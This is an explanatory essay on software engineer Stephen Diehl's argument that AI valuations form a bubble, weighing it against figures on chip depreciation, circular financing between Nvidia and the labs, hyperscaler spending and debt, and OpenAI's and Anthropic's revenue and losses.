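# Stephen Diehl on the money behind AI and the AI bubble

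## Who Stephen Diehl is and what the essays claim

Stephen Diehl is a software engineer and writer in London who works on financial technology. Outside programming, Diehl is known mostly for a long campaign against cryptocurrency. In 2024 and 2025, Diehl began to write similarly critical pieces about the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, arguing that investors had built a financial bubble around a useful but limited technology. A bubble is a period when asset prices are far above what the assets can earn.

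Diehl's technical writing is older than either campaign. The posts Diehl lists start in 2012 with Haskell, a programming language popular among computer scientists, and move through compilers to machine learning. Since 2023 they have included a post that fits the early language model GPT-2 into a single function, guides to fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples), and a line-by-line reading of code that speeds up language models on graphics chips. So Diehl's opinions on what the models can do are informed by using them and studying how they work. The financial opinions have weaker support, because their figures come from press reports.

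Diehl also had first-hand experience of crypto. In a Financial Times profile, published in Spanish by El Cronista as *Por qué las criptomonedas son una estafa y un casino*, Diehl recalled trying to sell blockchain technology, the decentralised databases on which cryptocurrencies run. Writing against crypto instead brought Diehl a following and death threats.

In June 2022 Diehl and 25 other technologists, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the novelist Cory Doctorow, sent the leaders of both parties in the US Congress a *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022). They asked Congress not to give the crypto industry a "regulatory safe haven" and called blockchain "a solution in search of a problem". Diehl explained in *Countering the Crypto Lobby* that the wording was a compromise between critics who saw some merit in some crypto assets and critics who saw none.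 Diehl was among the harsher critics, and *Popping the Crypto Bubble* (Diehl, Akalin and Tseng, 2022), published the same month, makes the case against crypto more fully in 308 pages.

### The financial terms, in one example

Suppose a company buys $100 million of AI chips and rents them out over the internet. The purchase is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that will last for years. Accountants spread the cost over the years the company expects the chips to last, and the amount deducted from each year's profit is called depreciation. If the chips are expected to last five years, depreciation is $20 million a year. If rents bring in $40 million in the first year, and power and staff cost $10 million, the company reports a profit of $10 million (40 − 10 − 20). Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, is minus $70 million (40 − 10 − 100).

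A company can therefore report a profit while large amounts of cash flow out, and the size of the profit depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If customers will rent them for only three years, the yearly charge rises to about $33 million and the profit becomes a loss of about $3 million. David Rosenthal, who was at the chip designer Nvidia in its first months, raised this worry about AI chips in the blog post *Depreciation* (2025). His precedent was Bitcoin mining machines, which had an estimated economic life of 16 months, although miners spread the cost over five years in their accounts. They charged $20 a year for every $100 of machinery, when $75 would have been more accurate.

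Investors also look at run-rate revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) and valuation. If rents in December came to $4 million, the company can advertise run-rate revenue of $48 million, although it brought in only $40 million that year. If an investor then pays $50 million for a tenth of the company, its valuation becomes $500 million, even though only $50 million has changed hands. For a company on the stock market, the valuation is its market capitalisation, which is the share price times the number of shares.

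At first-year rates, the chips will earn $30 million a year after running costs, or $150 million over five years. An investor can justify a price of $500 million only by expecting the company to buy many more chips and rent those out profitably too. If that expectation is badly wrong, $500 million is a bubble price, and the fall towards what the business can earn is a correction. Diehl uses "correction" to mean something more violent, a crash.

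The chip maker might have lent the company $60 million of the purchase price. It would still record a sale of $100 million, but more than half of that would be its own money coming back. This is called circular financing. It can make demand look stronger than it is, which matters a good deal for AI.

The hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Meta. Much of the demand for this computing comes from frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models.

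### The essays and their dates

Diehl makes the financial case in two short polemics. The first, *What is AI actually worth?*, attacks AI valuations and the people who pay them. Diehl's index of AI posts dates it 17 June 2025 and lists it under a slightly different title. The second, *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, followed on 18 July and argues for the claim in its title. Neither essay contains a financial model or a date for the crash.

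The older AI essays are a different kind of writing. *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, from March 2024, traces public hostility towards AI to distrust that the technology industry had earned over the previous decade. *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, which Diehl dates 14 September 2024, is cultural criticism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most mental work, and kayfabe is the wrestling term for presenting staged events as real. Diehl casts startup founders as the heroes and AI safety advocates as the villains, whose warnings of doom also help to draw in money. The essay connects talk of AGI with funding but gives no sums or market forecast.

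*AI Slopocalypse 2027* (2 May 2025) is easier to misread. It parodies *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the previous month in which AI takes over AI research. In Diehl's version, AI mass-produces junk content instead. The line that the stock market "has gone up 30% in 2026" is a joke, taken almost word for word from the original, and should not count for or against Diehl as a forecaster.

The dates on Diehl's essays are not fully reliable, because he revises old posts. The June 2025 essay mentions studies in which about 95% of corporate AI projects failed, but that figure became famous only in August 2025, through a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Diehl probably revised the essay after its listed date.

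Diehl's financial case dates from mid-2025, and nothing later seems to have replaced these two essays. Diehl (2026), in *Crypto in 2026*, a long attack on stablecoins, prediction markets and the Trump family's tokens, did not discuss the money behind AI. Diehl's index lists no further essay on the subject, and no later statement has turned up on Diehl's Substack or Bluesky accounts.

### The argument in outline

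Diehl wrote for effect and did not lay the argument out in steps. Put in order, the two essays come to roughly this:

1. The models are useful, but as an incremental gain. Diehl uses them to start routine code, to brainstorm and to reword documentation, and considers them too unreliable for most office work.
2. Progress has slowed while its cost has soared. Diehl calls the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, a revolution, and the step from GPT-4 to its successors a minor revision that cost vastly more.
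3. Money flows in for reasons that have little to do with likely returns. Executives dream of doing without staff, fund managers have capital that they must place somewhere, and the promise of AGI excites both groups.
4. Revenue falls far short of spending. Diehl put the technology giants' AI spending for 2025 at more than $300 billion, and Amazon's return at perhaps 20 cents on the dollar.
5. Valuations nonetheless assume a steady run of breakthroughs. They stand in the trillions, where Diehl thinks the industry is worth tens of billions.

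Diehl concludes from these that a severe crash is inevitable. The July essay also concludes that the crash would benefit software by leaving cheap infrastructure behind. A reader can accept either conclusion without accepting the other.

Diehl's argument depends heavily on his claim that progress is slowing. If models keep improving quickly, a tool that cannot do most office work this year may be able to in two years, and revenue that is small compared with this year's spending may grow enough to justify it. The imaginary chip company took in only 40 cents in its first year for every dollar it spent on chips, yet it would still make a profit over five years. A low first-year return is damning only if there is reason to think later years will be no better, and Diehl's reason is the slowdown.

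Diehl has since published evidence against it. *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?*, from February 2026, describes building a library of about 900 lines with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in two half-hour sessions. Category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics, and Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Diehl had been repeating the exercise with successive models, and reported that they could barely write valid Lean a year earlier but had become "exponentially better in the last six months".

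Diehl gave much of the credit for the February results to software that feeds the proof checker's error messages back to the model so it can try again, and found that longer reasoning brought no obvious gain in quality. The model still needed help with proofs that required several steps of planning. Proofs are also a special case because they either pass the check or fail, and Diehl had already exempted tasks with such clear-cut answers from the June 2025 complaint that nobody can really measure progress. Even so, the February report is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 claim that serious users could see progress slowing. Of the five premises, this one has held up worst, and Diehl has not since said how losing it would affect the rest.

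Much of the June essay is about motives, but that material supports the conclusion less than its length suggests. An investor can buy out of fear or fashion and still get a good asset. Bad motives help explain how a wrong price could last, but someone first has to show from revenue and costs that the price is wrong.

### How this differs from the case against crypto

The AI essays repeat three themes from Diehl's earlier writing on crypto. *The Token Disconnect* described a Silicon Valley short of real breakthroughs, venture capitalists who unloaded assets on later buyers, and a "quasi-religious movement" around the technology. In the June essay, Diehl also partly attributes the AI boom to crypto, arguing that after the crypto and metaverse busts, investors rushed into AI as the last growth story left.

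The core of the crypto case is harsher. In *The Case Against Crypto*, Diehl argued that a coin, unlike a share, has no company behind it that earns income, so every dollar one holder takes out comes from a later buyer. If ten people pay $100 each for a token and the exchange keeps $50 in fees, the ten can never get back more than $950 in total, however high the quoted price goes. Gains and losses would cancel out if there were no fees, but the fees mean that the players as a group must lose. Diehl also found no offsetting social benefit, arguing that some simpler technology serves every lawful purpose better. In *The Complete Argument Against Crypto*, Diehl's answer to people who worry about throwing out the baby with the bathwater was "There is no baby." By 2026 Diehl allowed one exception, for dissidents and for savers under hostile governments who need a payment system that the state cannot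 block, but added that it justified almost nothing the industry sells.

Diehl is much less critical of AI than of crypto. He calls AI "a real, durable and lasting industry" but complains about the price. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* distinguishes bubbles that grow from overoptimistic forecasts of real growth, as with internet companies in the late 1990s, from those that grow from a belief that underlying value no longer matters, as in the Dutch tulip mania. The distinction fits Diehl's views well, since he has compared crypto to tulips and AI to the dot-com boom.

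This changes what Diehl has to prove. If a coin earns nothing, any price above zero is too high, and a critic can say so without examining any accounts. AI companies have customers and revenue, so the dispute is over amounts, which makes Diehl's case against AI more moderate than his case against crypto and easier to refute. He has to show that the gap between price and worth is enormous, trillions against tens of billions, and that it will stay enormous as revenue grows. The essays contain only a few figures relevant to this.

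The remedies also differ. Diehl wants the state to act on crypto, and by 2026 was proposing sanctions to destroy the worst offshore exchanges. In the two AI essays, Diehl doesn't ask for new laws, and instead expects and hopes that the market will correct the problem.

Diehl calls the AI crash "inevitable", and the crypto writings also give some idea of how much to read into that word. *The Case Against Crypto* called collapse "the inevitable fate of all cryptocurrencies". Prices fell steeply in 2022, and many small coins became worthless. But four years later Diehl was describing an industry backed by a federal statute, with hundreds of billions of dollars in stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to redeem for a dollar. Diehl may have been right about what the coins were worth, but anyone who bet on the timing would have lost money.

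## Why companies and investors put money into AI

Diehl argues that "the primary driver of corporate AI spending" is executives' hope of running their companies almost without staff, which he calls a delusion. Management consultants encourage this hope, he says, by selling plans for an AI "transformation", which bring them years of further work and give executives an excuse if the plan fails. The company often ends up with a chatbot for employees or a tool that searches internal documents. Neither has much to do with its main business, but the board can say it has an AI strategy.

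Diehl says investors fund the labs that build the models. Venture capital funds buy in first because they have money they must invest. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and the Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds buy in later at higher prices. Talk of AGI keeps them all interested. This account is plausible, but Diehl offers little evidence for it.

### Corporate projects and the 95% figure

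Diehl gives one number for the corporate step, the 95% failure rate, which he probably added when he revised the June essay. "Failure rate" appears twice in the sentence, which suggests he inserted it hastily. He credits the figure only to "some recent studies". The most likely source is *The GenAI Divide*, an MIT report that Fortune (2025) covered on 18 August. It came from NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that works on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

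The NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. (Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.) They counted a custom-built tool as a success only if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had succeeded. So the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and about one in four of those that did succeeded. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40% of organisations saying they had deployed one.

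Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, dismissed the report as clickbait with obvious flaws in its data. A second article in Fortune (2025) argued that investors had misread it as a verdict on AI as a whole. The report is decent evidence that many early corporate projects disappointed the people who ran them, though it doesn't reliably establish an exact rate. It also doesn't show why executives started the projects, which Diehl claims to know.

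The evidence on programming is better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

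The gains shrink because people still have to review, test and launch what the AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. At that elasticity, if code and human review count equally towards a finished product, doubling the code without adding review raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

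A further loss occurred once the software reached the public. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

These results weaken an executive's case for doing without staff, because the staff are the bottleneck. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, Demirer suggests moving people to the later stages of the work or hiring more people for those stages. Buying the tools can still make sense, since a tool that helps a team release 30% more software could easily be worth its price. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which is where Diehl's complaint about pointless chatbots applies.

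### AGI as kayfabe

Diehl's comparison with wrestling helps explain how enthusiasm could survive disappointing projects. AGI has no agreed definition, so a lab can say it is getting closer and nobody can prove otherwise. Diehl thinks this vagueness benefits almost everyone. Venture capitalists get deals, journalists get readers, researchers get grants by tying their work to AGI, and even critics get an audience. When a company misses a deadline, it calls the delay "responsible development" and the story continues. Funding then depends more on the story than on what the models can do.

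AGI seems to have played a part in at least one very large deal. Zitron writes in *The AI Demand Bubble*, a long attack on the industry's finances, that $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depended on the lab either going public or reaching AGI. The contract presumably had to define the term.

Diehl is less clear about whether the performers mean what they say. In the kayfabe essay, Diehl first calls industry leaders insincere, then describes the system as "less a conscious deception" than something that reinforces itself. In the June 2025 essay, Diehl mocks "true believers". The argument is also very hard to refute by citing what people say, because Diehl treats enthusiasm, warnings and criticism all as part of the show. The models' performance is a better test. If the models keep improving, the people who predicted it were describing something real, whatever their motives. Diehl's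 own experiments in early 2026 suggested that the models were improving.

### One company, three funding rounds

Suppose a venture fund buys a fifth of a startup that plans to build AI models for $20 million. The fund's managers took their backers' money to invest it, so they can't just hold cash, and AI looks like the only source of growth left. Diehl calls this attitude TINA, short for "there is no alternative". Two larger investors then buy new shares, and each purchase slightly dilutes the first fund's stake.

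| Round | Buyer | Price paid | Share bought | Valuation | First fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venture fund | $20 million | 20% | $100 million | 20%, worth $20 million |
| 2 | Larger venture fund | $100 million | 10% | $1 billion | 18%, worth $180 million |
| 3 | Sovereign wealth fund | $1 billion | 10% | $10 billion | 16.2%, worth $1.62 billion |

In Diehl's account, a later round validates the first fund's bet without the startup needing any customers. The fund has received no cash, but it can show its backers an 81-fold gain and use that to raise a bigger fund.

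If the startup then lists on the stock market at $2 billion, the first fund's shares are worth $324 million and the second fund's $180 million, both well above what they paid. The sovereign fund's shares are worth $200 million, a loss of $800 million. Late investors are not always as helpless as Diehl suggests. They often negotiate the right to get their money back first if another company buys the startup, and with that right the sovereign fund could recover its whole $1 billion in a $2 billion sale.

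OpenAI's valuations have followed a similar path. In *Portents Of Doom* (2026), David Rosenthal quotes valuations rising from about $86 billion in early 2024 to about $852 billion by spring 2026, in four steps of between 1.67 and 1.91 times. The reported target for a stock market listing, which OpenAI has postponed, was only about 1.23 times the last valuation. Rosenthal also quotes an estimate by the economist Torsten Slok that AI now takes 87% of venture funding, which fits Diehl's picture of investors all backing the same story. But fast-growing revenue could also produce these valuations, so they don't show on their own that anyone has overpaid.

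Diehl's list of late buyers also leaves out Amazon and Google. By Zitron's count, Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI, while Google has put $10 billion into Anthropic and may invest up to $30 billion more. Both companies also sell computing to the labs, so they can profit from a stake without finding a buyer for it.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Circular financing became prominent only after both of Diehl's essays. In September 2025 Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help build data centres, which OpenAI would fill with Nvidia's chips. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, cited a New Street Research estimate that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments.

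Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, so chips that sell for $35 billion cost Nvidia roughly $9 billion. Even if its $10 billion stake in OpenAI became worthless, Nvidia would be about $16 billion ahead. But OpenAI would have to get the other $25 billion from customers, lenders or other investors, so Nvidia's money can't account for all of the demand.

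Some smaller deals are more complicated. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. Kahn also describes Nvidia renting its own chips back from Lambda, a similar company that had bought them with loans secured by the chips.

Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI has changed several times. It began as a letter of intent, and by February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026). In July Axios relayed reports that Nvidia might instead guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio and separately finance $350 billion of chip purchases. An arm of SoftBank, which Diehl cast as a gullible late buyer, is developing the site, and SoftBank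 stands to borrow more cheaply if Nvidia gives the guarantee.

With a guarantee, Nvidia hands over no money at first, but lenders charge less because Nvidia has promised to pay if OpenAI can't. Kahn reported that startups had paid as much as 15% to borrow for data centres, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft. On $100 billion of debt, the difference between 15% and 9% is $6 billion a year in interest.

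Nvidia soon reduced its offer. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) put the new figure at under $120 billion, and the final figure was up to $105 billion. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the site. The guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under all its guarantees, according to *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (EconoTimes, 2026).

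That is less than Nvidia's profit over its last two quarters, about $125 billion. The telecoms suppliers of the dot-com era were much more exposed. According to Kahn, the five largest had extended customers financing worth more than 123% of the suppliers' combined earnings. But the comparison somewhat understates Nvidia's risk, because its profits depend on the same boom. If OpenAI couldn't pay, demand for AI chips would probably be falling too, and Nvidia would owe the money just as its sales shrank.

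### How much of the demand is circular

The cloud companies don't publish the share of their AI revenue that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Zitron collected estimates from bank analysts. For 2026, Barclays estimated the two labs' share of Amazon's AI revenue at 73%, while a UBS analyst estimated it at 59%. Wells Fargo estimated that the labs account for 70% or more of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft replies that 90% of its cloud revenue comes from outside the two labs, but its cloud revenue also includes office software and part of LinkedIn.

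Zitron suggests that the labs' share for Google is at least 70%. The UBS estimates in the same article imply about 56%, with $35.6 billion from the labs' computing and $28.3 billion from the service through which Google rents AI models to other businesses. Zitron would also count much of the $28.3 billion as lab revenue, because those businesses often rent Anthropic's models. But they are outside customers paying for AI, and Zitron says such demand hardly exists.

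The labs pay their cloud bills partly with customers' money and partly with investors' money, and only the money that came from the cloud companies themselves is circular. Even a 70% share therefore wouldn't mean that 70% of the demand is circular. The circular part could still be large in some cases. Barclays expects OpenAI to spend $44 billion with Amazon from 2026 to 2028, which is less than the $50 billion Amazon has invested in OpenAI.

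The stakes also affect reported profits. When a lab raises money at a higher price, companies that already own shares in it may have to record the increase as income, even if they have sold nothing. If the second investor in the invented startup had been a cloud company, the third round would have added $800 million to its profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal operations. Baolian Wang, in an analysis that Rosenthal quotes, attributes this income to such paper gains and estimates that it raised the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 12%.

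This is close to the pattern Diehl described, in which a later funding round validates an earlier bet, except that the gains now appear in the accounts of companies that ordinary savers own. Conversely, if a lab has to raise money at a lower price, its shareholders must record losses.

Defenders of the deals think they make commercial sense. In *On Circular AI Transactions*, the investor Vickery (2025) treats Nvidia's original $100 billion as a discount of roughly 30% on about $350 billion of computing, in a deal that also secured OpenAI a supply of scarce chips. Nvidia also had a reason to fund smaller cloud companies, because it would struggle to keep its high margins if its only large customers were a few giants. In DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, argues that real demand supports the boom, and the fund manager Gary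 Tan points to the strong finances of the companies paying for it.

These are good reasons to think the deals are rational for the companies that sign them, but they don't show that the deals are safe for everyone else. Vickery concedes that a group of companies is making a growing bet on OpenAI's success.

### The hyperscalers' cash and debt

The biggest gap in Diehl's account is the hyperscalers' own money. In the July 2025 essay, Diehl complains that a few technology giants will spend more than $300 billion on AI in a year. That is by far the most money that either essay describes anyone as actually spending, and his chain of venture and sovereign funds doesn't explain it. Through 2024 the giants paid for most of their capital expenditure with cash from their existing businesses, according to Stefan Hepp in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

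The companies may also have a motive that requires no delusion. In a passage Rosenthal quotes, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggests that the companies expect only a few winners and are racing to be among them. If four companies each have a one-in-four chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, each can justify spending up to $250 billion. If all four spend that much, their combined spending will equal the prize, even though none of them misjudged its odds. Diehl could accept this and still call the result a waste, but he would need to blame competition more than gullibility.

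Cash alone no longer covers spending on AI. The five largest spenders (the four hyperscalers and Oracle) issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Chicago Booth also reports that they have signed about $675 billion of leases that have not yet begun and don't count as debt.

More of the borrowing now happens outside these companies. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. This arrangement keeps the debt off Anthropic's books. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for less than the outstanding debt. Its promise is similar to Nvidia's and has the same weakness.

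Unlike the investors in Diehl's chain, a lender who buys a Microsoft bond at issue and holds it to maturity gets interest and repayment without needing a later buyer to pay more. Microsoft can repay from its software business even if its AI spending turns out badly. The Apollo and Blackstone company has no such business, so its lenders depend on Anthropic's rent, and after that on Broadcom's promise and the price of second-hand chips.

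## Whether revenue can justify the spending and the valuations

Anthropic can pay that rent only if its customers pay it enough, and most of the borrowing and building behind AI also depends on customers paying enough. Diehl doubts they ever will. His $300 billion figure for the technology giants' spending in 2025 turned out to be too low, and his figure of twenty cents on the dollar for Amazon was only half of what the analyst behind it had said. He also never explained why the whole industry should be worth tens of billions.

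### Twenty cents on the dollar

The $300 billion probably comes from press reports of the companies' plans, such as The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). These plans covered all kinds of capital expenditure, though Diehl writes as if all the money went on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

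The twenty-cent figure very likely comes from John Blackledge, an analyst at TD Cowen. In *The Amount Amazon Is Actually Making on AI*, Landymore reported that Blackledge had told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's cloud division had historically earned $4 of extra revenue for each dollar it spent, but was earning around 20 cents with generative AI. Blackledge also expected Amazon to get closer to $4 within a few years. Diehl left out that forecast and presented a figure describing an early stage as evidence of "a staggering waste".

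The ratio seems to compare one year's revenue with the same year's spending, and much of that spending goes on equipment that has barely begun to earn. Diehl would be right if every dollar of equipment earned only twenty cents a year. Amazon, for example, would then take in $100 over five years from renting out equipment it bought for $100, which would cover the purchase price but leave nothing for electricity or staff.

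The table shows an invented company. Each purchase it makes brings in 40% of its cost every year for five years, starting the year after the purchase, so every dollar spent eventually brings in two dollars, before running costs.

| Year | Spending | Revenue | Revenue per dollar spent that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | 0 cents |
| 2 | $200 | $40 | 20 cents |
| 3 | $400 | $120 | 30 cents |
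| 4 | $400 | $280 | 70 cents |
| 5 | $400 | $440 | $1.10 |

In year 2 this company looks just like Diehl's Amazon. The ratio doesn't recover properly until spending levels off, and AI spending hasn't. Amazon put the run rate of its cloud division's AI revenue at over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It plans to spend about $220 billion this year, which works out to about seven cents of revenue for each dollar of spending, worse than the figure Diehl quoted. A ratio that low could come from a failing business or from a healthy one that is building very fast.

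### What the giants spend now

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The total is up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the four companies would spend $1.15 trillion from 2025 to 2027, but their 2025 spending and 2026 plans already add up to that. Several estimates put the biggest technology companies' spending at over $1 trillion in 2027 alone, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

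Three of the four now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $18.2 billion to minus $7.6 billion, according to the investor Tunguz, and Alphabet's has also turned negative. Meta had $784 million left after a quarter in which it spent $31.1 billion, the research firm Zacks reported, and by late October The Next Web was describing its free cash flow as negative too. These companies can still report profits, but they have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at this rate.

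The cloud companies can point to signed orders to justify their spending. Tunguz counts $678 billion in orders still to be delivered at Microsoft, $514 billion at Google's cloud division and $496 billion at Amazon's, where the total was $364 billion three months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic placed a large part of these orders, so the value of the orders depends on whether the labs can pay.

### How much revenue would repay it

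IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports an estimate by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. He estimated that consumers and companies would have to buy roughly $800 billion of AI products over the life of the infrastructure of 2023 and 2024 to give investors a good return on it. That is $160 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or about $267 billion a year if it lasts three.

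Cahn's figure doesn't include later spending. If the $1.15 trillion for 2025 and 2026 all went on AI equipment that lasted five years, customers would have to pay $230 billion a year just to cover the purchase price. This estimate is somewhat high because buildings last longer than chips and some of the spending is unrelated to AI, but it excludes power, staff and profit.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Other companies also sell AI products, and Meta can earn a return on AI through better advertising without selling any. Cloud companies' sales to the labs shouldn't be added to the total, because the labs' customers ultimately have to cover those bills.

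The consultancy Bain & Company estimated that the wave of building would need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc. To reach that on their own, the two labs would have to slightly more than double their combined revenue every year for four years. Both have recently grown faster than that, but from a much smaller base.

### What the labs earn and lose

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year before. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, those shares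 became worth more, and the company recorded the increase as a loss, though it paid no cash. For example, if the shares a lender can claim rise in value from $10 million to $50 million, the company records a $40 million loss.

The operating loss, which excludes the notes, was only $693 million. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes employees' pay in shares and some donations. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company, so investors shouldn't ignore it. Without that pay, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter instead of a loss of $567 million. Its adjusted profit that quarter was about $2.5 billion.

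Even so, Anthropic's basic business has improved quickly. In late 2025 it was spending more on computing than it received from customers. By the second quarter of 2026 it had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Free cash flow for the half-year was about $3.45 billion, helped by capital expenditure of only $482 million. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, so the companies it rents from have paid for the chips and buildings.

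OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, and over half of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, probably for training models.

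In 2025, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion even without doing any research. Its revenue exceeded the direct cost of providing the service by about $5.6 billion, but it spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing and $1.57 billion on administration. Defenders of the labs often describe research as an investment in future models and argue that selling the current ones is profitable. For OpenAI that year, this was true only before counting sales, marketing and administration.

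OpenAI's revenue has since grown to $10 billion a quarter, but its losses have grown too (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The 2027 figure is based on revenue tripling to about $105 billion.

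| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Valuation, early December | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, which account for nearly half of its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue lead look larger than it is, but the accounting difference is far too small to explain the gap in losses.

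### Tens of billions or trillions

Diehl claims that AI's true market value is "measured in the tens of billions, not trillions", but he gives no calculation and doesn't say which companies he includes. If he includes Nvidia, the claim is wrong, because Nvidia's profit over two quarters is more than that.

The claim was easier to defend in June 2025, if applied only to the labs. OpenAI was heading for $13 billion of revenue that year, and Anthropic had taken in less than $1.2 billion in six months. A sceptic could reasonably have valued two fast-growing companies with huge losses at $90 billion. But in May 2026 Anthropic reported run-rate revenue above $47 billion, so a value just under $100 billion for the whole industry would have been about twice one lab's annualized revenue. By the third quarter, the two labs' combined sales were running at more than $100 billion a year.

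A company can have high sales and still be worth little if it sells at a loss, so the industry's value depends on its eventual profit. If investors pay 25 times yearly profit, Diehl's value of $90 billion implies that the whole industry will settle at a profit of $3.6 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted profit is already running at nearly three times that. Diehl's figure could still prove right if competition or a funding crisis wiped out nearly all the profits, but he would have to argue for such a collapse, and he doesn't do so in the two essays.

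The market valuations are also hard to defend. Together, Anthropic's share price and OpenAI's target imply a value of $2.65 trillion. At 25 times profit, the two labs would have to earn a profit of $106 billion a year, about as much as their current revenue. In the third quarter they had a combined operating loss of $14 billion. To justify the valuations, they need to increase revenue several times over and keep a good part of the increase as profit. If this takes many years, the profit has to be even larger to compensate for the delay.

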